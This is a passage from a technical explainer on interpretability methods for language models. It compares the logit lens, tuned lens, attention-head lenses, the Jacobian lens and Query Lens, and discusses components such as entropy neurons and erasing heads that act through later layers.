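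An unreadable list is therefore ambiguous, since entropy neurons and heads that pass on positions also produce such lists, because no token corresponds to what they write. If a change of coordinates makes the vector decode to sensible tokens on many texts, the vector had content that the plain lens missed. But it is hard to find such a change without adding the content ourselves.

### Models on which the plain lens fails

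GPT-2, the model on which nostalgebraist developed the logit lens, turned out to be a favourable case. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tried it on several other families and found it unreliable. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often just the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, their example passage gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. It failed there despite the variant that nostalgebraist had introduced in 2021, which keeps the model's own last layer and skips only the layers in between:

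LayerNorm(h + F_last(h)) × W_U

Here h is the residual stream at some earlier layer, and F_last(h) is what the last layer adds when it receives h directly.

Even where the lens gave readable tokens, it was biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability that the lens gives each token over a large sample of text and compared the result with the model's own averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters. With a bias that large, some tokens score high on nearly every text, so we learn little about a particular text from seeing them in its list.

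Belrose and colleagues offer two explanations. The final residual stream is h plus everything that later layers add, and the logit lens sets those additions to zero. If the additions have a large average, the model can come to rely on that average as a constant. A vector without that average is unlike what the final normalisation and W_U normally receive.

The other explanation is that the coordinates drift. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues computed a covariance matrix, which records how each pair of residual stream entries varies together across texts. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their matrices. In Pythia 12B, two entries with extremely high variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. With those entries removed, the matrices changed smoothly with depth. The final layer's matrix often differed sharply from those just before it.

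These results concern the running total, and the two explanations don't apply equally to single components. A missing average distorts a reading of the whole stream because that reading is meant to be a complete prediction. A component reading isn't meant to be one, and it uses the scale of the complete final stream, which includes all the later additions. Drift affects both kinds of reading, since a component's output goes through the same W_U.

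### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected both problems with one trained map per layer:

tuned lens(h) = LayerNorm(A h + b) × W_U

The matrix A changes the coordinates, and the vector b approximates the average of what later layers add. Training adjusts only A and b, to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution. A starts as the identity matrix and b as zero, so the lens begins as the ordinary logit lens, and training changes it only where this improves the match.

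Training is short, at 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total. Keeping the model's own W_U keeps the maps small. In GPT-2 Small, each layer's A has about 590,000 entries, while a new unembedding matrix would have about 38.6 million. Belrose and colleagues found that training new unembedding matrices took more steps and often gave worse predictions.

In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens and far less bias. A map trained for one layer usually also worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss, which was larger where the covariance matrices differed more (in Pythia 12B, the rank correlation between loss and similarity was −0.78). Maps also still worked after a model was fine-tuned. Belrose and colleagues applied maps trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On ordinary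 text, the divergence from the model's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with maps trained on Vicuna itself, and on chat data they found no significant difference.

The lens can also divide up a layer's reading by component. Because A is linear,

A (c₁ + c₂ + …) + b = A c₁ + A c₂ + … + b

so each component's share is A c, divided by a common frozen scale. The offset b belongs to no component, just like the offset of the final LayerNorm. There is a practical risk, however. Training fits A to whole residual streams, in which a few extreme entries can dominate. A single head's output may look nothing like a whole stream, and a good average match on streams doesn't guarantee a good translation of the head.

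### Trained lenses for attention heads

Two methods train their maps on attention outputs instead. Attention Lens, which dates from 2023 and was first applied to GPT-2 Small, trains a separate map for every head. It starts from z, the head's weighted average of value vectors before the output matrix W_O:

Attention Lens(z) = softmax(W_U norm(M z + b))

Vectors are written to the right of the matrices that multiply them, and "norm" is the model's final normalisation. The matrix M replaces the head's own block of W_O, and training fits M and b so that the result matches the model's final distribution.

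Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, object to this target. Most heads have no part in any given prediction, and many of those that do have a part carry out intermediate steps. Training every head's map to reproduce the final answer makes them all look as though they were producing it. Their alternative, HeadLens, works in two stages:

1. For each layer, train one map T(a) = A a + b on a, the output of the whole attention block, so that softmax(W_U norm(T(a))) matches the model's final distribution.
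2. Without further training, apply the same T to the output of each single head, p, which is z multiplied by that head's block of W_O.

Both methods minimise a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but they put the two distributions in the opposite order from the tuned lens. This order mainly penalises a lens for giving probability to tokens that have low probability under the model.

Che and colleagues compared the two on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and has 28 layers with 28 heads each. The task was to count the coloured polygons in 2,000 images, each containing between one and ten.

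| | Attention Lens | HeadLens |
|---|---|---|
| Maps to train | 784 | 28 |
| Parameters in total | about 362 million | about 360 million |
| Training time | 2,385 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Mean share of images on which a head's top token matches the model's answer | 0.405 | 0.157 |
| Best head's share of visual-feature tokens in its top ten, relative to the average head | 2.8 times | 5.8 times |

Attention Lens has the higher agreement but is less informative here. Under it, most heads from layer 14 onwards seem to encode the count, so it hardly distinguishes one head from another. HeadLens gives a sparser picture in which a few heads in layer 26 stand out. Heads 24, 25 and 26 of that layer appear central under both lenses.

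Activation patching provides an independent check on HeadLens. Che and colleagues replaced one head's output at a time with its output for an image with a different number of dots, and measured the effect on the answer's logit. Of the 784 heads, 43 passed their threshold for importance, and the three in layer 26 ranked highest. HeadLens gave the correct count as the top token for these three heads in 53% to 77% of cases.

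The other important heads were often unreadable. For half of the 20 most important heads, the top token was the correct count in 5% of cases or fewer. For the fourth most important, head 10 in layer 18, the figure was 3%. Che and colleagues believe that heads of this kind move information from the image to the text positions, where later heads turn it into a number. Their example of such a head is head 23 in layer 19. Its top token in that example was the Chinese character for "three", but its top token was correct in only 14% of cases overall, so individual examples can make a head look more readable than it is.

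Che and colleagues go too far in describing HeadLens as measuring what each head actually contributes. Their reason is that the reading passes through the model's own W_O, but the map T is still trained to match the final answer, and the formula adds the full offset b to every head. If a head writes nothing, p is zero, T(p) equals b, and the lens still produces a complete list of tokens. The normalisation makes this problem harder to see because it brings every head's translated vector to the same size. Running a zero vector through T would show which tokens come from the offset alone, and subtracting b before comparing heads would remove them.

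The counting task also has only ten possible answers, so a lens that always gave the model's most common answer would agree with the model at least a tenth of the time. An average of 0.157 is not far above that, so the evidence for HeadLens comes from the few heads that stand out. Those heads are in the second-to-last layer, where a plain projection is most likely to work, so they provide little evidence about how well the translation works in earlier layers.

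### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, does not train a map to match the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July, instead calculate how the model's later layers respond to a change in the residual stream. If we change the stream at position t slightly, the final vector changes at that position and at later positions t′, to which attention can carry the change. For very small changes the relationship is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. Averaging over positions and over 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer:

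J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t, over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all prompts

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

In the invented model, the Jacobian J from the head's output to the final vector is the matrix that swaps the two entries. J therefore maps (0, 2) to (2, 0), and the lens gives "Paris". If later layers had no average response to their input, J would be the identity matrix I, and the formula would reduce to the logit lens. A multiple of I gives the same result, because the normalisation removes the scale. At the same position, the Jacobian is always I plus a term for how later layers respond to the vector, because the residual connections also carry the vector to the end unchanged.

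The method needs the average because, on a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to produce a word with how it is using that concept in that text. A vector for "France" might raise "Paris" on a question about capitals and "wine" on a question about exports. Gurnee and colleagues want the part that holds across contexts, which they interpret as the model's readiness to put a concept into words, now or later in the text. They report that their qualitative results stayed the same when they counted only effects on the current position, held the attention patterns fixed, or varied the number of contexts in the average.

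In one example, the prompt asks Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to count to five and introspect deeply. The model's answer contains only the count, but the J-lens lists in the middle layers include "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". "Halfway" and "done" appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, the lists switch to the next token of the count. A lens that could show only upcoming output would not have shown the middle-layer words.

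For reading components, the J-lens has an advantage over the trained lenses. It has no offset, so the scores of everything in the stream at a given layer sum exactly to the score of the whole, provided they all use the same scale. But a J-lens score, unlike direct logit attribution, includes the average response of later components, so adding those components' own contributions would count the same effect twice. In the invented model, the head scores 2 for "Paris" under the J-lens and the MLP block directly contributes another 2, which add up to 4, but the logit is only 2.

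Because the lens averages over contexts, it misses a direction that makes a token more likely in half of them and less likely by the same amount in the other half. It also relies on derivatives, which describe very small changes, while a component's actual output can be large enough to change how later layers respond. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases. Even with the lens's correction, the lists are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

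Some of the noise comes from the average itself. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that certain positions contribute very noisy derivatives, which the J-lens weights as heavily as all the others. Their J++ lens, released in October, makes four changes:

1. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster.
2. It combines these Jacobians with learned weights, J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + …, which in practice mostly discard the clusters that produce poor readings.
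3. It passes influence backwards through the layers by a method called layerwise relevance propagation, which an earlier variant, the R-lens, had introduced to improve readings of early layers.
4. It filters out tokens that appear in the lists for spurious reasons.

The result is again a single matrix per layer and can replace J without any other change. On Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, though they present this result as preliminary. Learning the weights reintroduces some fitting, but only of one number per cluster instead of a whole matrix. Filtering the tokens makes lists cleaner but, like a frequency correction, can hide a component whose real function is to raise one of the filtered tokens.

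### Whether the model or the lens found the answer

Suppose a model works out the capital of France in layer 20, and its residual stream in layer 5 contains only "France". A map trained to match the final output on many such texts can learn to send the direction for "France" to the column for "Paris". The lens would then give "Paris" at layer 5, which correctly predicts the output but misrepresents what layer 5 contains.

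Belrose and colleagues defend training the tuned lens on the model's own predictions, rather than on correct answers, on the grounds that this gives the lens no reason to learn facts the model doesn't know. But the lens can still perform a step of the computation before the model does. According to Gurnee and colleagues, it does this in practice, tending to skip ahead to the output and miss the intermediate concepts that their own lens shows.

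Belrose and colleagues also ran a causal test, in which they found the directions in the residual stream that most influenced the tuned lens and removed them. These directions tended to have an unusually large influence on the model's output as well, which is good evidence that the lens does not rely on irrelevant features. But removing "France" would change both outputs whether it was the model or the lens that converted "France" into "Paris". The test therefore shows that the lens and the model depend on the same information, but not that the model has already made that conversion.

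The same doubt applies more strongly to trained lenses for heads. Training an Attention Lens can produce any linear map from the head's vector (128 entries in Qwen2.5-VL-7B) to the residual stream, and this map need not resemble the head's own output matrix. A good match then shows that the head's vector contains information that predicts the answer, but not that the head passes that information on.

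The J-lens is less exposed to this problem because it never uses the model's prediction as a target. But it relies on an average over a thousand prompts, which may poorly describe what later layers do on a particular text. A reading of "Paris" therefore shows that vectors like this one generally make the model more likely to produce "Paris", but it doesn't show that this vector did so here.

The plain logit lens may be enough for late layers, where Gurnee and colleagues find it useful and close to their own lens. This is what the formula would suggest, because J has less to correct when fewer layers remain, and after the last layer it is just a multiple of the identity matrix. A head in the last quarter of a model therefore usually needs no translation, and the exact arithmetic of direct logit attribution still applies to it.

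### A replication on GPT-2

In a small replication on GPT-2, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the next token at all 11 layers tested, which counts against the claim that it improves on the logit lens in earlier layers. The replication fitted its J matrices on at most 150 sequences, while the original work used 1,000 prompts.

Each of these conditions could have hurt the J-lens. The J++ work suggests that noisy derivatives take many examples to average out. The plain logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less for the J-lens to correct, and the replication included no large models. The metric matters most, because a lens that shows "France" in a middle layer, where the model is still processing that concept, scores lower than one that already shows "Paris", even if "France" describes the layer better. Next-token accuracy would favour the tuned lens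 for the same reason. The final LayerNorm's offset, which favours common tokens, also helps the logit lens on this kind of test.

The result still shows that the J-lens is not a better general-purpose replacement for the logit lens, and that anyone who computes J from a few dozen texts for a small model should not expect improvement. It does not test whether the lens finds intermediate concepts in large models, but there is some independent support for that claim. Anthropic published commentaries from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and from Nanda, who replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic also requested, endorses the paper's central claims but says the lens will probably be a limited tool in practice, useful for tasks such as forming hypotheses about odd behaviour during an audit.

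New lens variants keep appearing, and no single score can rank them all. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) explains many of them and points to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for lenses meant to show what a model is working with internally. A sensible way to test such a lens is to check whether it recovers a known intermediate step, such as "France" in a question that mentions only the Eiffel Tower, and whether changing the vector it identifies changes the answer accordingly.

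### Neurons read through the J-lens

A neuron's output vector is fixed, so it is useful for studying whether coordinates change between layers. Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

Their first finding is the low rate of mixed outputs already mentioned, about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. A neuron can respond to unrelated texts and still promote the same output. For example, the neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" does so on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John".

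The figure depends on what the lens can show. A J-lens list contains only single tokens, so it could miss a second concept that has no token of its own. It could also miss anything that later layers use only in particular contexts. The readings are still useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons using each neuron's J-lens list, the texts that activate it, and automatic descriptions of it. Adding the chosen neurons' output vectors steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Because the selection used all three kinds of evidence, the result doesn't show how much the lens contributed.

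The second finding is that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If early and middle layers used very different coordinates, a vector moved from layer 10 to layer 20 should lose or change its meaning. Shone and Dunlap present their result as a challenge to the view that representations change from layer to layer, and they list Belrose and colleagues among the sources of that view.

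The two sets of measurements conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Covariance matrices describe how much the stream varies along each direction, which depends on both what information the layers write and which directions they use for it. If early layers write mostly spelling information and later layers mostly topic information, and each kind always uses the same directions, the covariance changes considerably with depth even though no direction changes its meaning. Moving a vector tests its meaning more directly. Tuned-lens maps also transfer easily between nearby layers, which fits a basis that is stable or changes slowly.

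The plain lens produces nonsense in the early layers of many models, even though a fixed basis would seem to make translation unnecessary. This may be partly because most of the evidence against the plain lens comes from whole residual streams, where missing averages and a few extreme entries can spoil a reading even if every neuron's vector is legible. The coordinates may also change mainly near the end of the model, in which case neurons in layers 10 and 20 could share a basis that W_U does not fit well. Shone and Dunlap claim stability across most layers, not all. Belrose and colleagues often saw the covariance change sharply at the final layer, and the J-lens lists of Gurnee and colleagues switch to the next token in the last few layers. One could test this by reading the same neuron vectors with both lenses. If the coordinates do change late, the two lists should disagree for early and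 middle neurons and agree only near the output.

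## Components that act only through later components

Even with better coordinates, the logit lens cannot make every component readable. Some components affect the prediction mainly by changing what later components do, and the tokens their own output favours may have little to do with that effect. In the Paris and Rome example, head B scored zero for every token, but the MLP block that separated the two cities wrote nothing without it.

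### Paths from a component to the logits

Suppose a component adds a small vector v to the residual stream. Each later block receives a changed input and changes its own output by roughly J v, where J is that block's matrix of derivatives. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, write the combined result, leaving out normalisation, as a product over all n later blocks:

change in the final vector ≈ (I + Jₙ) … (I + J₂)(I + J₁) v

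With only two later blocks, this multiplies out to

v + J₁v + J₂v + J₂J₁v

If two blocks follow a component, its output v can affect the logits by four paths: directly, through either block alone, or through both. The logit lens keeps only the direct path. A head in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small has 13 blocks after it, so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 paths, and only one is direct. Most of the others presumably contribute very little, but the head's token list doesn't show which ones matter.

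In a later block, v can change where a head attends, what the head copies from there, or whether an MLP neuron activates. It can also change the scale of the final normalisation without acting through a later block.

### Changing where a later head attends

A head's attention to a position depends on the dot product of a query, computed from the stream at the current position, and a key, computed from the stream at the attended position. An earlier component can change either one.

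Suppose a head that copies names gives "Mary" and "John" the same attention score of 1, so each gets 50% of its attention. An earlier component then changes the query so that the score for "John" falls to −1. The head's attention to "Mary" rises to 88%, and it now writes mostly "Mary". The earlier component has promoted "Mary", although its own output need not resemble any token. The S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit act on the name movers this way.

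Induction heads continue repeated text. If "A B" has occurred and "A" appears again, an induction head attends to "B" and raises the logit for "B". It finds the right position because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has written there that the preceding token was "A", which changes the key the induction head computes at that position. The previous-token head's output is at a different position from the prediction, so its direct effect on the prediction is exactly zero.

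Researchers can trace this route with arithmetic similar to direct logit attribution. With the key held fixed, the attention score is linear in the query, so it splits into one term for each part of the query. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses this property to attribute attention scores to particular features and measure how much of each score those features leave unexplained. The resulting contributions to attention scores show why a head attended to "Mary", but they don't provide a token list for the component responsible.

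### Supplying what a later head copies

An earlier component can also change a later head's value vectors, which determine what the head passes on from the positions it attends to. Suppose an MLP block writes "Paris" at the position of the word "France", and a later head copies "Paris" to the end of the question. The MLP block's token list is readable and correct, but the block's direct contribution to the answer is again zero.

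Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads that specialise in such relaying. They used the J-lens vectors, the directions in a layer that the J-lens associates with single tokens. For each head, they measured how much W_OV lengthens these vectors compared with random ones, and how reliably the output for each vector resembles that vector more than the others. Considering only the middle layers where J-lens lists are coherent, they called the 1% of heads that did best on both measures "broadcast heads". They found no comparably distinct group of heads when they repeated the search with neurons' output vectors or with randomly rotated J-lens vectors.

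Gurnee and colleagues then set the broadcast heads' outputs to zero at every position. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random heads in the same layers. In the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 J-lens tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% for the control. The model's top next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the control.

The first result partly follows from the method, since J-lens vectors were used to choose which heads to remove and the J-lens was then used to measure the damage. A behavioural test by Gurnee and colleagues avoids this problem. They inserted a concept into the model's internal state and checked whether the model reported it. Removing the broadcast heads lowered the reporting rate from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing random heads did not lower it. Heads can therefore matter a great deal for some tasks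 but have little influence on the next token of ordinary text, and a search that ranks heads by that influence would probably miss them.

### Switching on a later neuron

An MLP neuron activates when the stream points in the direction of its input weights, so an earlier component can switch it on by writing in that direction. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) applies this idea to "next-token neurons", whose output weights line up with one token. If an attention head's output has a large dot product with the input weights of a neuron for "go", the head helps to predict "go", even if its own output does not point towards that token. The paper compares prompts on which a head strongly activates such a neuron with prompts on which it does not, and uses GPT-4 to look for what distinguishes them.

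Reading components through the vocabulary can miss these connections completely. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) studied a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture, trained from scratch. Oskin tested whether, in pairs where one component drives the other, the tokens the first writes match the tokens the second responds to. When the first component was read through W_U and the second in the terms of its own layer, the correlation was −0.02, as if the two were unconnected.

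Oskin then interpreted both components in the second one's coordinates. To do this, Oskin built a table of how each token is represented at the input to that layer's MLP block, substituting the token into many texts and averaging the resulting inputs. The correlation rose to a still modest 0.28, and the real pairs beat a random control of the same size in 76% of cases. The earlier near-zero result had come from comparing two different sets of coordinates.

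Oskin also built a connection by hand. An added head marks a token, and a neuron added two layers later responds to the mark, so that an edit takes effect only where the token has occurred earlier in the text. The signal can use a randomly chosen direction that no other component is set up to read. The logit lens would list unrelated tokens for that direction, although its function is simple and known in advance. In a related test, Oskin drove one of the model's own trained neurons from two layers earlier, and 86% of the effect passed through that neuron.

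MLP blocks respond to some directions much more than to others. Gurnee and colleagues fed single vectors of length 1 into the next layer's MLP block and divided the length of the output by the typical length for a random vector. They call this ratio the gain. The gain for J-lens vectors was close to 1 in early layers, rose to about 10 in the middle layers and fell again near the end. For neurons' output vectors, it stayed near 1 throughout.

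Gurnee and colleagues caution that the gain is a useful but only approximate first measure of what an MLP block does in normal use, because the response to a direction may depend on what else the residual stream contains. A gain of 1 means that the next block responds about as strongly to the neuron's vector as to a random vector of the same length, not that later blocks ignore the neuron. The gain measures the size of the response but not which tokens the response favours.

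### Changing the final scale

The entropy neurons described earlier lengthen the final residual stream by writing into directions that W_U maps close to zero, so the final normalisation shrinks all the differences between logits. If two tokens share all the probability and their logits differ by 2, the leading token has 88%. Making the stream one and a half times as long reduces the difference to 1.33 and the leading token's probability to 79%, so the model makes the same top prediction with less confidence.

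Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by calculating how much of each neuron's output vector lies in the directions that W_U stretches least (12 of the 768 directions in GPT-2 Small). The neurons with the largest share of their output in those directions also had the largest share of their effect on the loss come through the normalisation scale. Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern, and results for five other models, including Phi-2 and Gemma 2B, were broadly consistent.

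One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small is 11.2378 (layer 11, neuron 2378). Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activation at its average and compared the loss token by token. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is correct, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes" with high confidence, and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

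The effect was much larger on repeated text, where the model has good reason to be confident. Stolfo and colleagues took 100 passages of 100 tokens and repeated each one. During the repetition, they capped the neuron's activation at its average over the first copy. The entropy of the output, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, fell by up to 70%. Capping some of the other entropy neurons slightly raised the entropy, so these neurons don't all change entropy in the same direction.

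Induction heads control this neuron. Stolfo and colleagues disabled the three strongest induction heads by forcing them to attend only to the first token, where heads often attend when inactive. Disabling head L5H1 alone significantly lowered the neuron's activation, and disabling the other two as well brought it close to its level on unrepeated text. Applying the logit lens to an induction head's output would therefore show that the head raises the repeated token's logit, but not that it also lowers the model's confidence in that token through neuron 11.2378.

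The scale is probably not the only way normalisation restrains confidence. When Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of its output fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and they suspect that the loss of its entropy neurons explains only part of the drop. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that base models and their post-trained versions share most of their entropy neurons, with very similar weights, and concludes that these neurons cannot explain why the models differ in confidence. But the neurons may still contribute, because similar weights do not rule out different activations.

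Entropy neurons can also affect which answer the model gives. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models a false statement followed by the same sentence without its ending, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They then replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 with averages. Of the answers that had matched neither the false statement nor what the model had learned, 2.5% switched to the false statement, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. Of those that had matched what the model had learned, the rates were 0.4% and 0.2%, respectively.

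The entropy neurons' overall effect exceeded that of about 99% of random sets of neurons in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, but it was less distinctive in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B. Entropy neurons thus suppress copying from the context, though they rarely determine the answer. Rescaling alone normally cannot change which token scores highest. It can do so if the final LayerNorm has an offset, because the offset's contribution to the scores does not shrink with the rest and can change the top token when two are nearly tied. Llama-3-8B has no such offset, so its changed answers must come from the neurons' small direct contributions to the scores.

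### Heads that erase an earlier head's output

A component's output may not last until the final layer. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some components free up space in the residual stream by removing what earlier components wrote, because a model has many more neurons and head outputs than the stream has dimensions. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of this in GELU-4L, a model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 dimensions.

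To track a component's output b through the model, they used the projection ratio:

ratio = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

Here a is the residual stream at a later point. A ratio of 1 means all of b is still present, and 0 means none of it is left. On 300 samples of text, the ratio for head L0H2 stayed at about 1 from when the head wrote its output until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention block in layer 2. Six of that layer's eight heads consistently wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output, and together they typically cancelled 91% of it.

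Janiak and colleagues tested whether the two outputs point in opposite directions only by coincidence. They subtracted L0H2's output from the input that the six heads use to compute their value vectors, and left it in the stream everywhere else. This raised the ratio after layer 2's attention block from 0.12 to 0.91. The six heads therefore erase L0H2's output because they read it, so this is another case of one head supplying another's values.

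Direct logit attribution counts a head's output and the later erasure of that output as separate contributions. Suppose L0H2 adds 3 to a logit difference and later heads subtract 2.7 by erasing its output. Attribution then gives L0H2 a large positive score and the later heads a large negative total. But if we delete L0H2, the later heads have nothing to erase, so the difference changes by only 0.3.

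Janiak and colleagues measured this effect on 30 texts, using the difference between the model's two most likely next tokens at each position. For the six erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that depended on L0H2. The correlation between L0H2's scores and the erasing heads' scores was −0.70. On average, the erasing heads removed 61% of what L0H2 appeared to contribute.

Janiak and colleagues then constructed prompts on which direct logit attribution would mislead. L0H2's output happens to align with a few tokens, including "bottom", "State" and "Church". On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and attribution credits L0H2 with favouring it over "top". When they replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, the credit hardly changed, so L0H2 was not favouring "bottom" because of anything in the prompt. In the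 same test, the scores of four other heads with high direct contributions changed sharply, as expected if they were responding to the prompt.

Testing only prompts that end in "bottom" would make L0H2 look like a head for that word. Janiak and colleagues recommend varying the correct next token so that such spurious scores average out. They studied one head in one small model, so their result doesn't show how common the pattern is. They also did not identify which components use the head's output before the erasure.

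Large scores that cancel are also common in bigger models. Across 18 models, Oskin found that the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. Oskin attributes most of this to carrying information between layers and keeping it organised, which could include erasure. But we can't distinguish erasure from components that favour different tokens using the totals alone.

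### Reading a vector through its indirect effects

If the logit lens fails because it keeps only the direct path, an obvious remedy is to keep the other paths as well. Lee and colleagues do this for features of sparse autoencoders. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector v, which it adds to the reconstructed stream. Their method, Query Lens, scores tokens by

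W_U (I + Jₙ) … (I + J₁) v

Query Lens computes derivatives on a reference input, so its lists may depend on that input. The J-lens instead averages derivatives over many prompts. The Query Lens formula would apply equally to a neuron's output vector, though Lee and colleagues tested it on learned features.

For a layer-0 feature in GPT-2 Small, the logit lens returns tokens including "resil", "Haram", "biologist" and "ecology", while Query Lens returns tokens including "forestry", "deforestation", "forests" and "WWF". For a layer-13 feature in Gemma-3-1B, the logit lens returns a mix of word fragments from several languages, while Query Lens returns first names such as "Nicky", "Rhonda" and "Pablo".

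Lee and colleagues checked the lists against the model's behaviour by fixing a feature's activation at several strengths on 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and recording the 25 tokens whose ranks rose most. The output score is the share of these tokens that are also in the lens's top 25. GPT-5-nano also rated, from 0 to 10, how well each list fits a single theme.

| Model | Output score, logit lens | Output score, Query Lens | Theme rating, logit lens | Theme rating, Query Lens |
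|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6% | 15.2% | 4.87 | 5.95 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 10.6% | 4.10 | 5.34 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 9.3% | 4.58 | 5.30 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 9.4% | 5.06 | 6.96 |

Query Lens did better in every row, but for the last two models the confidence intervals of the output scores overlap. Even in its best result, only about 4 of the 25 most strongly promoted tokens were on the list. The lists therefore became more coherent but still did not accurately predict what the feature does. One reason may be that fixing an activation at a high value is too large a change for derivatives to describe well.

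The advantage over the logit lens grew with the feature's distance from the output, as expected if the missing paths are the problem. Both lenses became less accurate with distance because more blocks lie between the feature and the output. The tuned lens did no better than the logit lens on the output score. Lee and colleagues attribute this to training the tuned lens on whole residual streams and then applying it to the vector of a single feature.

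The gains were much larger on the input side. A second version of Query Lens traces the encoder vector back through the earlier layers to the token embeddings to find which tokens would activate the feature. In GPT-2 Small, the Query Lens list for a feature included an average of 39.3% of the tokens that most activated it in real sentences, compared with 7.8% when Lee and colleagues projected the encoder vector directly onto the embeddings. For one layer-11 feature, the direct projection list included "stuff", "grain" and "banks", while the Query Lens list included "Food", "grocery" and "famine".

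Lee and colleagues also asked whether different layers respond to different parts of the same vector. For each pair of layers in GPT-2 Small, they fitted a linear map, restricted to 64 dimensions, from 1,000 decoder vectors in the earlier layer to the later layer's responses. Maps into the same later layer overlapped much more than maps into different later layers. They propose that each layer reads features through its own small set of directions. However, they compared the maps' column spaces, which describe what a layer writes in response. The overlap could arise because each layer writes in characteristic directions, whichever parts of the vector it reads.

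## Computation spread over many components

Query Lens follows a component's output along more of its paths to the logits, but it still gives one list per component. Some predictions depend on hundreds or thousands of components, and for these, each list may be accurate but reveal little about how the model reached its answer.

Researchers use the word "distributed" for three quite different situations. Suppose a model continues "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Italy". Perhaps 20 heads each place "Italy", or tokens plainly related to it, near the top of their lists. Each contribution is readable, and the only difficulty is their number. Alternatively, thousands of neurons may each raise "Italy" by a tiny amount while shifting other tokens in a seemingly random way, so "Italy" becomes visible only when we add their contributions together. Or a single head may have several jobs, such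 as raising "Italy" on this prompt, continuing repeated phrases in another text and closing brackets in a third. Its logit lens reading can be clear on each prompt, but a label taken from one prompt will be wrong elsewhere.

A model can combine all three, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

### How weak contributions add up

A hypothetical model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 100 components that contribute to its prediction. Each component adds 1 to the correct token's score. It also adds random noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, to every token's score. The noise is independent across components and tokens.

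In a single component's list, the right token's score is one standard deviation above the average. About 15.9% of a normal distribution lies higher than that, so in a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the right token typically ranks around 16,000th. A reader who looks only at the top 20 tokens would not see that this component helps produce the answer.

In the sum, the right token gains 100, while the standard deviation of the noise grows only to 10, by the same square-root rule as for sums of neurons. This puts the right token ten standard deviations above the average. The largest of 100,000 independent noise values is usually about 4.4 standard deviations above the average, and its expected value is at most √(2 ln 100,000), or about 4.8. The right token therefore ranks first by a wide margin.

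The change from invisible to obvious happens quickly. The table leaves out the noise on the correct token itself, which moves that token's rank somewhat up or down.

| Components in the sum | Right token's height, in standard deviations | Expected number of tokens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15,866 |
| 4 | 2 | 2,275 |
| 9 | 3 | 135 |
| 16 | 4 | 3 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 10 | practically 0 |

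If each component adds only 0.1 to the right token, then by the same arithmetic it takes about 2,000 components to reach 4.4 standard deviations. One MLP block of GPT-2 Small has more neurons than that.

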